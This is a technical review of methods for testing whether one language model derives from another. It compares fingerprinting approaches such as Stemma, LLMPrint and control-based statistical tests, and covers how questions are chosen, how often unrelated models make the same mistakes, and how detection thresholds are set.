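Fang and colleagues built sets of well-known, borderline and very obscure facts for each of four models. When asked about the borderline facts again, each model repeated its own answers 84% to 93% of the time, while the other models gave the same answers 44% to 79% of the time. On well-known facts, the other models matched 78% to 96% of the time, so agreement on those facts is poor evidence that one model derives from another. On the most obscure facts, each model repeated its own answers only 39% to 45% of the time.

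KBF's rule for keeping questions resembles Stemma's stability cut-off, although KBF's name refers to a boundary. The rule covers more kinds of variation than Stemma's, which changes only the order of the options. But it doesn't require a minimum margin between the top two answers, because the auditor sees only text, even from the genuine model. An answer that is barely ahead of another could therefore pass a few repeated checks by luck. The results also don't show whether these answers survive fine-tuning. KBF aims to detect any replacement of the advertised model, so a fine-tuned descendant that answered differently would count as a success for KBF but a miss for a provenance test.

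### Distinctiveness from a separate filter

Stemma chooses questions with large margins so that the source's decisions survive in derived models, and uses other criteria to make those decisions distinctive. It drops a question if the source's decision is the correct answer, or if the background model makes the same decision as the source in at least half of the four orders. It then ranks the remaining questions, favouring those on which the background model agrees least with the source.

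Yang and colleagues' formula shows why it is harder for image methods to combine a large margin with an unusual answer. These methods start with an image that every competent classifier labels alike and alter it until the owner's classifier makes a mistake. Altering it further increases the margin, but eventually unrelated classifiers make the same mistake. Exam questions don't have to start from agreement among models. One model may strongly prefer neon because of something in its training data while others strongly prefer phosphorus, so its answer can be unusual and still have a large margin.

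This approach may leave few usable questions, because the source has to be firmly wrong in a way that other models are not. A source that knows the subject well will probably supply fewer. When Zhang and colleagues began with 1,000 candidate questions, the test was noticeably worse at catching descendants with few false alarms than when they began with 3,000. Starting with 5,000 or 6,000 gave no consistent further gain. Other models may also share the source's firm mistakes, since a badly worded question can lead many models to the same wrong option. Stemma relies on the background model to identify such questions.

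### Which comparisons bear on the choice

Zhang and colleagues measured what their selection steps add, using 40 probes each time. At a threshold that flagged at most 1% of unrelated pairs, random questions caught 14% of related pairs. Choosing at random among questions the source got wrong raised this to 44%, and applying the cut-offs for stability, margin and background agreement raised it to 67%. Ranking the remaining questions raised it to 88%. The experiment can't show how much the margin contributes by itself, because they introduced the three cut-offs at once and the ranking combines the margin with background agreement.

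The same benchmark compares Stemma with LLMPrint, which caught 7% of related pairs at that threshold. This is weak evidence against probes near a boundary, because Zhang and colleagues ran a reduced version of LLMPrint, with 100 word pairs instead of the usual 300 and 200 search steps per pair instead of 1,000. The two methods also record different kinds of decision, so a difference in margin is only one of several possible causes of the gap in results. In its developers' own trial, LLMPrint caught 94% of the fine-tuned descendants of Llama-3-8B from text replies alone, with no false positives.

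A direct test would apply the same filter for unusual answers to one pool of questions, then build one fingerprint from the questions with the largest margins and another from those with the smallest. Nobody appears to have published such a test. If the small-margin fingerprint missed descendants that the large-margin one caught, that would justify the margin's weight in the ranking. If both did equally well, their accuracy would come mostly from the filter for unusual answers. Based on Zhang and colleagues' timings, running a second fingerprint for each source over all 770 pairs in their benchmark would take about eight hours on one GPU, excluding the time to load the models.

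## Choosing questions that unrelated models answer differently

A question that the source answers firmly is still a poor probe if most other models give the same answer. Suppose the source answers an easy question correctly. One of its descendants might give that answer 95% of the time, and an unrelated model 90%. A match then multiplies the odds that the suspect is a descendant by 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. If the source instead makes an unusual mistake, such as choosing neon as the first element chemists isolated, a descendant might repeat it 80% of the time and an unrelated model 10%, so a match multiplies the odds by 8. If the questions were independent, ten matches on easy questions would multiply the odds by about 1.7, and two matches on unusual mistakes would multiply them by 64.

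This depends on the 10% figure. If half of all unrelated models also chose neon, a match would multiply the odds by only 1.6. The tester therefore needs to know how often unrelated models make each of the source's mistakes.

### Errors in manuscripts and in models

Historians who study hand-copied texts use the same reasoning. When the original is lost, they try to reconstruct the family tree of the surviving manuscripts by comparing them passage by passage. Passages that match in every manuscript help little, because any careful scribe would have reproduced them. A shared slip such as "horse" for "house" is also weak evidence, because many scribes might make it independently. But if two manuscripts omit the same clause and give the same bishop the same wrong name, then one scribe probably copied from the other, or both copied from a third manuscript with those errors.

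Scholars call the resulting tree a stemma, and Zhang and colleagues named their method after it. They match questions with passages, models with witnesses and decisions with readings. They liken the older fingerprinting methods, which compare the wording of replies, to the study of handwriting and parchment. The analogy is weaker for unrelated models, because they have no common ancestor, whereas all the witnesses to a work descend from one lost original. Unrelated models may still have learned from much of the same public text, so they can pick up the same mistake from the same web page.

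A model's errors can also be used to identify its family without comparing it to one particular source. *ErrorTrace* (Zang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) maps the mistakes characteristic of each model family and uses a suspect's own mistakes to decide which family it belongs to. The method correctly identified the family of 23 of 27 base models that were not in its training set (85%), compared with 16 for the baseline (26 percentage points lower). It also traced 34 models made by fine-tuning, merging or pruning (removing some of a model's weights). These results support the idea that descendants keep their family's mistakes. But this accuracy does not measure how often the method would assign a model from some other family to one of the known ones, which is the error that matters most to an auditor with a single source and a single suspect.

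A tester could instead record what kind of mistake a model makes. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) presents a taxonomy of mistakes, such as misreading a question's intent or giving an incomplete answer. These categories are much less specific than a particular wrong option on a particular question, and are probably too broad to show descent. Many models misread questions, and one of the paper's test cases uses the method to find differences between two versions of Google's Gemini, so the profile can change within a single family.

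### Unrelated models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. This measure excludes questions that both answer correctly, where any two good models agree. They used recorded answers from two leaderboards: 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford University's Helm, and 349 models on 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, and found that the models' departures from human ratings were correlated too.

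Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. On average, the models matched 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, and there the models matched 42.3% of the time, against 12.7% by chance. Every pair of models on Hugging Face matched more often than chance, as did 97.5% of the pairs on Helm.

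These averages include some related pairs. A Llama 3.2 model that handles images and a related Llama 3.1 text model, for example, gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the Helm questions that both missed. But related pairs don't explain the high average. In a regression on the Helm data, the predicted agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies was still 60%, and having the same developer added only about two percentage points. Accuracy mattered more, with predicted agreement rising to about 74% for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

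Unrelated models tend to agree more often on their wrong answers as they become more capable. This can make copying harder to establish, because disputes are likely to involve capable models. However, capable models are also wrong less often, and a provenance test counts a match only when the suspect and the source are both wrong. Suppose an unrelated model is wrong on half of the questions in a fingerprint and agrees with the source on 60% of those. It matches on 30% of the fingerprint. A stronger unrelated model that is wrong on only 30% of the questions, and agrees with the source on 74% of those, matches on 22%. Which effect is larger depends on the questions, since other strong models may well get the same questions wrong as the source.

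In the Helm data, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. They both missed roughly 3,100 questions, about 22% of the total, and gave different answers on only about four of those. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated direct relationship between the two models. Independent training seems very unlikely to produce such close agreement, which is higher than that of the two Llama models. An undisclosed connection or a fault in the recorded answers would be a likelier explanation. A benchmark with family labels taken from public documents would still list the pair as unrelated and count a false positive against any test that flagged it.

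Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, made a similar comparison among 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. For each pair of models, Bradley calculated a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which their matches exceeded the number expected from random choice among the wrong options. The lowest z-score was 2.97 and the median was 13.15.

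A z-score of 13 rules out chance, but it doesn't mean that most of the errors match. In the median pair, both models got about 4,592 of the same questions wrong. With nine wrong options per question, random choice would produce the same wrong answer on about 510 of them, with a standard deviation of 21. A z-score of 13.15 then corresponds to about 790 matches, or 17% of the shared errors instead of 11%, far below the 42% average on Hugging Face. The two studies used different models and different records of their answers, so the amount of sharing apparently depends a lot on which models a tester looks at. A tester therefore can't apply one figure from the literature to every source.

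When Bradley grouped the models by their shared errors, the groups partly matched the developers. Anthropic's models were grouped together, and the Llama models formed a cluster that split into smaller and larger models. This supports the premise of ErrorTrace but complicates a test of derivation, because models that one developer trained separately may still share mistakes. However, Meta-Llama-3-70B-Instruct differed sharply from every other model, including Meta-Llama-3-70B, the pretrained model Meta made it from. Bradley doesn't explain why. If the recorded answers are sound, a test based on shared errors could miss even an openly documented descendant.

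Faulty answer keys cause some of the shared errors. All 37 models missed the same 160 MMLU-Pro questions. On one of these questions every model chose the same option, and on six others 36 of the 37 did. In six of these seven questions, the marked answer was wrong or more than one option was right. The models agreed because they had found a right answer that the key omitted. Bradley regards such questions as exceptional, but they matter disproportionately in provenance testing because they look like excellent probes. The source model answers them firmly in every option order and the key marks its answer as a mistake, yet unrelated models give the same answer.

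Models may also share confident mistakes when the answer key is sound. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 graduate-level GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both missed the same 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. GPT-4.1 matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 10 of their 14 shared errors, and Claude Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12. By chance, the models would have matched on 27% to 38% of shared errors, after allowing for each model's habit of favouring certain letters. The numbers are small, and the result for Opus could be luck. Some of the questions may also be faulty, since all four models missed six of them, including one where they all answered D and the key says B.

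The models usually repeated these shared mistakes when Ding asked the questions again. On average, GPT-4.1 repeated its majority answer in 84% to 93% of samples, and the Claude models repeated theirs in 70% to 87%. A mistake that one model makes by a large margin can therefore still be common among other models. Bradley's experiments with GPT-4o suggest one reason why a model may be consistently wrong. Bradley asked it nine reading-comprehension questions 1,200 times each, in random option order and without the passages that contained the answers. It chose the same wrong option more than 99% of the time on three of them. When Bradley also removed the question and left only the options, GPT-4o still strongly favoured some of them. The wording of the options may therefore partly explain consistent mistakes, and other models that read the same options may have the same preference.

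Models choose some wrong options far more often than others, so a tester needs to estimate chance agreement separately for each question. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, do this for 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they use the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question match. Suppose all 36 miss a four-option question, with 30 choosing neon and 6 choosing oxygen. Two of them picked at random would agree about 71% of the time, rather than the 33% expected if models chose evenly among the three wrong options. Agreement on neon is therefore weak evidence that the compared pair is linked, while agreement on chlorine, which none of the 36 chose, is much stronger evidence.

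A pair's score is then its agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance. A pair expected to agree 40% of the time that agrees 55% of the time scores (0.55 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.25. Even after this correction, the average score was about 0.14, both for the pairs whose ordinary prose was most alike in meaning and for those whose prose was least alike. The popularity of certain wrong options therefore explains only part of the agreement.

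### How Stemma looks for unusual mistakes

Stemma's first filter drops every question that the source answers correctly according to the key, which removes most of the answers that any good model would give. A source that answers 70% of the 3,000 candidate questions correctly has 900 left. One that answers 90% correctly has 300, and at least 40 of those must pass the cut-offs for stability and margin. A 70% source would also have 300 left from the pool of 1,000, which did worse in the benchmark. A tester with a strong source may therefore need harder questions, on which even strong models can be firmly wrong. In runs by dozens of graduate students who wrote their own prompts, 28% of the GPQA questions were ones that GPT-4.1 got confidently wrong for every student who tried them.

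The rule also discards some good probes. If the source correctly answers a question about an obscure fact that few other models get right, a suspect's matching answer is evidence that it derives from the source. KBF, which checks whether a reseller's service runs the advertised model, keeps such questions, but Stemma drops them before checking how other models answer.

The second filter measures how common a mistake is. The tester puts each question to an unrelated background model, by default Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, in the same four option orders, and calculates

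b(q) = (orders in which the background model picks h_S(q)) / (all orders).

Stemma keeps the question only if b(q) is below 0.5. If the background model picks neon in one of the four orders and phosphorus in the other three, b(q) is 0.25, so Stemma keeps the question. If it picks neon in two orders, b(q) is 0.5, so Stemma drops the question. This filter can also remove questions with faulty keys, because a background model that knows the right answer will choose it in most orders, as the source did. If the background model doesn't know the answer, the faulty question stays in the set.

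Written as a formula, the score by which Stemma ranks the survivors is

Score(q) = clip(z(r), −2, 2) − 0.5 · z(b).

The terms z(r) and z(b) are z-scores relative to the survivors for the same source, and clip limits values to between −2 and 2. The table shows the calculation for two invented probes. It assumes the tester pools three background models, so b is the fraction of matches out of twelve. The survivors' margins have a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.50, and their values of b have a mean of 0.11 and a standard deviation of 0.14.

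| | r | z(r) | z(r) after the cap | b | z(b) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 2.45 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 3/12 = 0.25 | 1.0 | 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5 |
| Probe B | 1.60 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0/12 = 0 | −0.8 | 1.4 + 0.4 = 1.8 |

Probe B ranks higher even though its margin is smaller, because none of the background models made the source's mistake. Without the cap, probe A would have scored 2.6 and come first.

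With the default single background model, b is much coarser. Four orders allow only the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the cut-off leaves only 0 and 0.25. The ranking can therefore only separate questions on which the background model never made the source's mistake from those on which it made it once. If half the survivors have b = 0 and half have b = 0.25, their z-scores are −1 and 1, and that one match lowers a question's score by one point, as much as one standard deviation of margin. Any other split lowers it by more. If only one survivor in twenty has b = 0.25, the match lowers the score by about 2.3 points, over half the four-point range to which the cap limits the margin.

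A value of zero is also weak evidence that a mistake is rare. If 30% of unrelated models consistently make it, there is a 70% chance that the one model the tester picked does not, and b would then be 0. If the tester picked three models independently, the chance that none of them made the mistake would be about 34%, and with ten models it would be about 3%. Real models share errors and so are not independent, which makes the true chances for three or ten models higher. Tieman and Markou's estimate from 36 other models is much finer-grained for each question, but it requires running all of those models, and for Stemma each must answer thousands of questions in four orders.

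### What the selection adds

In the first check with Qwen-2.5-7B, the related suspect matched the source on 32 of 40 random questions, and the unrelated one matched on 21. When Zhang and colleagues used 40 questions selected with Stemma, the related suspect matched on 39 and the unrelated one on 10, which is what guessing among four options would produce on average. The gap grew from 11 questions to 29, mostly because the unrelated model matched on fewer questions. Soft similarity rose from 0.75 to 0.80 for the related model and fell from 0.56 to 0.33 for the unrelated one.

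The full benchmark gives firmer evidence than these two pairs. At a 1% false-positive rate, the test caught 14% of related pairs with random questions and 88% with the full selection. Zhang and colleagues also report these figures separately for pretrained and instruction-tuned sources, which each account for half of the related pairs.

| How the 40 questions were chosen | Pretrained sources | Instruction-tuned sources | All sources |
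|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.347 | 0.224 | 0.143 |
| At random from the source's mistakes | 0.367 | 0.551 | 0.439 |
| The same, after the cut-offs for stability, margin and b | 0.571 | 0.796 | 0.674 |
| By rank, after the cut-offs | 0.918 | 0.857 | 0.878 |

Only the second row isolates the effect of using mistakes. Using them raised the count from 11 to 27 of 49 for instruction-tuned sources, but only from 17 to 18 for pretrained ones. The ranking helped pretrained sources more, adding 17 pairs for them and only 3 for instruction-tuned sources. A plausible reason is that nearly all of a pretrained source's relatives have gone through instruction tuning, which changes many answers, so the size of the margin matters more. The experiment can't confirm this, because the ranking uses both the margin and b.

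With random questions, the figure for all sources combined is lower than the figure for either kind of source alone. The two kinds apparently have different typical scores, so a single threshold high enough for one is too high for the other. After the full selection, the combined figure lies between the other two. Selecting questions therefore seems to make scores from different sources more comparable, as well as separating related pairs from unrelated ones.

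Adding probes helps up to a point. To compare fingerprints of different lengths, Zhang and colleagues used a score that covers only false-positive rates up to 5% and runs from 0.5 for random ranking to 1 for perfect ranking. With 3,000 candidate questions, the score was 0.878 for 10 probes, 0.945 for 20, 0.946 for 40 and 0.948 for 100. A tester could halve the number of queries from 160 to 80 and lose almost nothing on this measure. The remaining errors probably come from particular pairs of models, such as descendants that have changed a great deal or unrelated models that share many of the source's mistakes, since using 100 probes barely improved the score. A larger pool of candidates partly makes up for a short fingerprint. Choosing 10 probes from 5,000 questions gave a score of 0.908, but choosing 10 from 6,000 gave a lower one.

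The choice of question collection matters more than the number of probes. MMLU questions caught 86 of the 98 related pairs, compared with 84 for MMLU-Pro, 70 for CommonsenseQA and 57 for CosmosQA. MMLU-Pro's extra options should make it harder for two models to choose the same wrong answer by luck, but they brought no gain here. They also need more queries, because a ten-option question has ten orders, so 40 questions would take 400 queries. Zhang and colleagues suggest that knowledge questions, which have clearer right answers, give more specific evidence than common-sense questions.

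The CommonsenseQA results complicate that explanation. With instruction-tuned sources, tests using CommonsenseQA identified 44 of 49 related pairs, slightly more than the 42 identified using MMLU. With pretrained sources, they identified only 24, compared with 45 using MMLU. Tests using CosmosQA identified fewer pairs than those using MMLU for both kinds of source, with 34 of 49 for instruction-tuned sources and 27 for pretrained ones. An auditor whose source is an instruction-tuned chat model may be able to use some common-sense collections, but would have to test each one first.

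The choice of background model matters surprisingly little, given how coarse b is. Replacing Phi-3.5-mini with Yi-1.5-9B-Chat lowered the number of related pairs caught from 86 to 84, while Gemma-2-9B-IT also caught 86. Pooling the answers of all three raised the number to 88. A difference of two pairs could easily be noise, because the suspects' answers were sampled at random. With forty probes, the test can probably tolerate a few mistakes that are more common than b suggests.

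However, none of the three background models comes from a developer in the benchmark. The hardest unrelated pairs in the benchmark are Qwen models of different generations or sizes, and Phi may not share the mistakes that Qwen models have in common. An auditor with a Qwen source could use an unrelated Qwen model as the background, so that b would be high for those shared mistakes. Zhang and colleagues didn't try this. It is risky because developers don't always disclose how their models are connected. If the background model shared an ancestor with the source, the filter would remove the inherited mistakes that the test relies on.

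## Questioning the suspect and deciding how much agreement is enough

With the fingerprint complete, the tester turns to the suspect. After calibrating a template on 100 practice questions, the tester puts the 40 probes to the suspect in all four option orders, which makes 160 queries. Each query needs a fresh conversation, since a service that remembers the previous order may simply repeat its earlier choice. The tester extracts the letter from each reply and maps it back to an option, and the reply counts as a match if that option is the source's recorded decision. Zhang and colleagues then compute the agreement score as

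A(S, T) = (matching replies) / (K × C),

where S is the source, T is the suspect, K is the number of probes and C is the number of options per question. With 40 probes and four options, the denominator is always 160, however many replies turn out to be unreadable.

Suppose the suspect gives 150 readable answers, and 128 of them match. The score is 128 / 160 = 0.80. Among the readable answers alone, the match rate is 128 / 150, or about 0.85.

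The score of 0.80 is less precise than a score from 160 independent replies would be. A model that picks an option in one order usually picks it in the others, so the four replies to a question largely repeat one another. The standard error would be about 3 percentage points if all 160 replies were independent, and about 6 points if the four replies to each question always agreed, because there would then be only 40 independent observations. The true value probably lies in between, so a suspect that scores 0.80 is hard to tell apart from one that scores 0.75.

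### What unreadable answers do to a descendant

Each invalid reply counts as a miss, which lowers a true descendant's score. The table shows how quickly the score falls as invalid replies increase, for a hypothetical descendant that matches the source's decision in 85% of its valid replies.

| Readable replies out of 160 | Matches | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 136 | 0.85 |
| 150 | 128 | 0.80 |
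| 120 | 102 | 0.64 |
| 80 | 68 | 0.43 |
| 40 | 34 | 0.21 |

In the last row, the descendant scores below 0.25, the expected average for a model that picks options at random but always answers readably. The match rate among readable replies is the same in every row, so a large gap between that rate and the score indicates a problem with extraction.

The tester should then read the invalid replies. Cut-off explanations, or empty replies from a service that hides its reasoning, are probably caused by the 16-token limit. Refusals are harder to interpret because they may come from a filter in front of the model. An exam collection that covers subjects such as virology or computer security can trigger such a filter.

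If the same few questions get invalid replies in all four orders, their content is probably the cause. Invalid replies scattered across the whole fingerprint more likely come from the template or the token limit. If the suspect gave readable answers to 98 of the 100 practice questions in the calibration run but to only 60% of the probes, the tester needs to find out why before trusting the score.

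Any repair has to apply to every model in the comparison. If the tester raises the token limit for the suspect but leaves the unrelated models at 16 tokens, the suspect's score rises for reasons other than descent. Loosening the extraction rule after seeing a low score is worse, because the tester can keep adjusting it until the suspect appears to be derived from the other model.

### Why 0.80 does not settle the case

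A score of 0.80 looks high compared with that of the unrelated model in Zhang and colleagues' first check, which matched the source on a quarter of the selected questions. But unrelated models may score higher against another source if many models share its mistakes. A heavily retrained descendant might score lower than an unrelated model from the source's own developer, for example 0.60 against 0.65.

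Stemma doesn't provide a cut-off score for an auditor to apply to a new suspect. Zhang and colleagues scored each of their 770 pairs and measured how well the scores ranked related pairs above unrelated ones. A figure such as the share of related pairs caught at a 1% false-positive rate depends on a threshold, but they found that threshold afterwards, using pairs whose relationship they already knew.

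Nikolić and colleagues' test and LLMPrint each have a rule for reaching a yes or no. The benchmark that compared them with Stemma also left out those rules and used only the raw match rates. Both methods did poorly because of how their match rates perform when chat templates vary, and the benchmark didn't test whether their decision rules are sound. An auditor with a Stemma score can therefore still consider borrowing one of those rules.

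### Requiring the source to beat every control

Nikolić and colleagues reject any fixed cut-off, because the agreement that remains after fine-tuning depends on how heavy the fine-tuning was and how different the new task is from the old one. Agreement between unrelated models also varies widely. In one of their collections, pairs of pretrained models gave the same first token on an average of 33% of random prompts, but two sizes of GPT-2 did so on 64%. They instead test whether the suspect agrees with the source more than with each of several control models.

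The prompts are unfinished sentences of five to twenty words, such as "The surgeon prepared the instruments for a delicate". The tester sends the same prompts to the source, the suspect and every control. For each control, the null hypothesis is that the source is no closer to the suspect than that control is. A z-test then checks whether the observed gap is too large to be explained by the choice of prompts.

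Suppose the tester uses 1,000 prompts. The suspect's first token matches the source's on 45% of them and a control's on 38%. The pooled rate is 41.5%, so the standard error of the gap is

√(2 × 0.415 × 0.585 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022,

and z = 0.07 / 0.022 ≈ 3.2. If the two models were really equally close to the suspect, a gap this large in the source's favour would turn up by luck about 7 times in 10,000.

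The source has to beat every control, so one such result isn't enough. Running many tests also creates more chances for a lucky result, so Nikolić and colleagues apply the Holm–Bonferroni correction. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With *m* controls, the smallest must be at most 0.05 / *m*, the next at most 0.05 / (*m* − 1), and so on up to the largest, which must be at most 0.05. If any p-value fails, the tester stops and does not conclude that there was derivation. Here is the example with two more controls.

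| Control's agreement with the suspect | z | p-value | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 6.4 | below 0.0001 | 0.05 / 3 = 0.017 | Pass |
| 38% | 3.2 | 0.0007 | 0.05 / 2 = 0.025 | Pass |
| 41% | 1.8 | 0.035 | 0.05 / 1 = 0.05 | Pass |

The source agrees with the suspect significantly more often than each of the three controls does, so the test reports derivation. If the third control had agreed with the suspect on 42% of prompts instead of 41%, its p-value would have been about 0.09 and the test would not have reported derivation. The result depends almost entirely on the control closest to the suspect.

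The correction is stricter than this verdict requires. Holm–Bonferroni limits the chance that at least one of several tests succeeds by luck, but here all of them must succeed. If some control is as close to the suspect as the source is, that control's own test already limits the chance of a false verdict to 5%. Suppose the three p-values are 0.0007, 0.03 and 0.04. Each is below 0.05, but the second exceeds its limit of 0.025, so the suspect is cleared when it could safely have been flagged. The stricter correction lowers recall somewhat but does no other harm.

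### Why a paired test fits better

The 45% and the 38% come from the same 1,000 prompts and the same 1,000 replies by the suspect, but the z-test treats them as if they came from separate sets of prompts. On some prompts, most models choose the same continuation, so the source and the control both match the suspect. Those prompts can't show which of the two is closer to it.

A paired test, such as McNemar's, ignores them and counts only the prompts on which exactly one of the two models matches the suspect. Suppose both match on 300 prompts. The source alone then matches on 150 and the control alone on 80, and

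z = (150 − 80) / √(150 + 80) ≈ 4.6.

The evidence is stronger than the ordinary z-test suggested. When the source and the control tend to match on the same prompts, the ordinary test is too likely to miss descendants.

The ordinary test can also overstate the evidence. To save queries, Nikolić and colleagues tried choosing each prompt from up to 64 random candidates, taking the one on which the known models disagree most. This reached about the same accuracy with 500 prompts as random sampling did with 3,000. But if the source and the control nearly always differ, the suspect can rarely match both. With the same match rates of 45% and 38%, and only 50 prompts on which the suspect matches both, the paired z falls to about 2.6, while the ordinary test gives 3.2. Nikolić and colleagues say that the statistical guarantees no longer hold when prompts are chosen this way, but they kept the same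 test.

### More prompts, lower precision

The evaluation used two collections of public models. The first contained 10 well-known pretrained models with between 1 and 4 billion parameters, and 100 models fine-tuned from them. The second contained 57 smaller pretrained models, 383 derived ones and 148 with no known relationship to the rest. Without assuming a particular source, the test found the pretrained model closest to the suspect, then checked whether that model was significantly closer than all the others. Precision is the share of its findings that identified the right parent, and recall is the share of derived models whose parent it found.

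| Prompts | Precision, first collection | Recall, first collection | Precision, second collection | Recall, second collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 2,000 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

With 3,000 prompts, recall was 89% and 82%, and precision stayed between 90% and 95%. Five different sets of 1,000 prompts gave results within a few percentage points of one another, so the choice of prompts made little difference.

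Using more prompts raises recall but lowers precision, because the test detects differences in similarity, and derivation is only one cause of them. When agreement is around 40%, the source needs a lead over a control of about 5 points to pass with 500 prompts, about 2.6 points with 2,000, and less than half a point with 100,000. Derivation usually produces a large lead, which a few hundred prompts are enough to detect. Unrelated models also differ slightly in how similar they are to the suspect, because of shared training data or similar size, and with enough prompts the closest one's small lead becomes statistically significant.

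The 5% limit therefore covers only chance in the choice of prompts. Nikolić and colleagues state that it doesn't cover their two working assumptions, which are that derived models resemble their parents and that the controls show how much resemblance to expect without derivation. They could check these assumptions only by experiment. When they checked the first, the true parent was the most similar model for 93% of derived models in the first collection and 89% in the second.

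An auditor can go badly wrong on the second assumption. Cutting the control set to four models chosen at random lowered precision to 55% in the first collection and below 10% in the second. The first collection consists mostly of general-purpose models, which are reasonable controls for one another. The second includes models for medicine and programming, so four random controls will often include nothing comparable to the suspect. For example, a suspect that writes code might agree with an unrelated coding model on 45% of prompts and with four general-purpose controls on about 30%. The test would wrongly identify the coding model as its parent. Adding to the controls a second unrelated coding model that agrees on 46% would overturn the result.

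Controls can also be too close to the source. A control that secretly descends from the source will agree with a true descendant nearly as often as the source does, so the test will miss the connection. Nikolić and colleagues advise choosing independently developed models that match the source's domain and abilities. They add that with careful matching, the number of controls should matter much less than it did when they drew controls at random.

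They also tested the case auditors face more often, where there is one named source. Precision was then close to 100%, and recall stayed the same. But the false cases paired each suspect with a randomly chosen wrong parent. A real auditor names a source because the suspect already resembles it, so innocent suspects in real disputes will be harder to clear than those in the trial.

### A threshold from models known to be unrelated

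LLMPrint takes the comparison from the other side. Nikolić and colleagues measure how closely each control agrees with the suspect, and so need a fresh baseline for every suspect. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* puts the source's fingerprint to a group of models known to be unrelated and measures how closely each one agrees with the source. The resulting threshold serves for every later suspect. It is

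τ = μ + 1.64σ,

where μ is the mean of the unrelated models' scores and σ is their standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 5% of unrelated models will score above τ, and the paper accordingly describes the threshold as having a one-sided 95% confidence level.

Setting the threshold from unrelated models suits Stemma better than the z-test does. The z-test assumes that the tester draws prompts independently and at random, but Stemma uses 40 deliberately chosen probes and asks each one four times. A threshold from unrelated models doesn't depend on how the tester chose the prompts, as long as every model answers the same ones.

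Suppose twelve unrelated models answer the fingerprint in the running example, and their scores have a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.06. The threshold is 0.30 + 1.64 × 0.06 ≈ 0.40, and the suspect's 0.80 is far above it. The tester then adds a thirteenth model, trained separately by the source's own developer, and it scores 0.70. The mean rises to 0.33, the standard deviation to 0.125 and the threshold to 0.54. The suspect still passes, but so does the thirteenth model, which the tester knows is unrelated, because the formula averages the most important comparison with the other twelve. Under a rule like Nikolić and colleagues', the suspect would have to score clearly above 0.70, and a lead of 10 points is not overwhelming when each score is uncertain by several points.

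The number and kind of unrelated models matter as much as the formula. The LLMPrint trial calibrated its threshold on 13 models, but they come from only seven families. Three are Qwen models, two are from Microsoft's Phi series, and two are GPT-2 and a compressed version of it. Models from one family tend to score alike, so the 13 scores provide less information than 13 independent scores would. None of the 13 is a Llama or Mistral model, although two of the five sources are. Six have 1.3 billion parameters or fewer. Models that small may answer Stemma's exam questions badly or unreadably, which would lower their scores and pull the threshold down.

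Even if the 13 scores were independent and normally distributed, a new unrelated model would have about a 7% chance of exceeding τ, not 5%, because the tester has to estimate both the mean and the standard deviation from those scores. Raising the multiplier from 1.64 to about 1.85 would bring the chance down to 5%.

The measured false-positive rates differed from 5% in both directions. With 100 queries per prompt, no source's rate was above 1.5%. When the researchers raised this to 200 for Llama-3-8B, the rate rose to 9.3%, or about 35 of the 373 unrelated models. The paper attributes the increase to heavy sampling raising the chance of spurious agreement. But more samples should measure each model's preferences more accurately, so some unrelated models may actually share many of the source's preferences, which noise had hidden. In either case, a "95% confidence level" that comes from a formula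 is a prediction, and a tester can check it only by trying the threshold on unrelated models that were not used to set it.

Ranking the suspect among the controls avoids assuming a bell curve. If the suspect is unrelated and is the same sort of model as the 13 controls, each of the 14 is equally likely to score highest, so the suspect would come top by luck 1 time in 14, or about 7%. To bring that down to 1%, the tester needs 99 controls and a suspect that beats them all. Zhang and colleagues report that calibrating and questioning a suspect took a median of 38 seconds on one GPU, so 99 controls would take about an hour, not counting the time to load them. Their benchmark contains 48 unrelated models for each source, but these descend from only six pretrained models, at least two of them Qwen models.

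The test assumes that the controls are the same sort of model as the suspect. If the suspect is a strong recent model and the controls are old and weak, its agreeing with the source more than all 99 controls do is little evidence of derivation. The controls should include the source developer's other models, models of similar ability and, if the suspect's operator names a different ancestor, models from that ancestor's family.

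The control group must exclude the background model that the tester used to choose the probes. Stemma's filter limits that model's agreement with the source on the finished fingerprint to 0.25 or less, at least as measured during selection. Including it would therefore make unrelated models look less similar to the source than they are.

### A set of possible ancestors

The third approach, *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, starts from a pool of candidate ancestors and tries to return a small set that contains every true one. It keeps the chance of leaving one out below a chosen limit, typically 5%. This suits a company that has found a flaw in one of several base models and wants to know which of them its products might descend from. It also works when the pool contains both the suspect's parent and its grandparent, where a test that names only the closest model would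 miss one.

For each prompt, the tester records a distance between each candidate's reply and the suspect's. The simplest distance is 0 if the first tokens match and 1 if they differ. The null hypothesis is that all candidates are equally far from the suspect on average. The tester then repeats these steps.

1. For each candidate, compute how far its average distance falls below the average of the pool, in units of its variability from prompt to prompt. Note the candidate that falls furthest below.
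2. For each prompt, shuffle the distances among the candidates at random, and recompute the largest shortfall. Do this 1,000 times.
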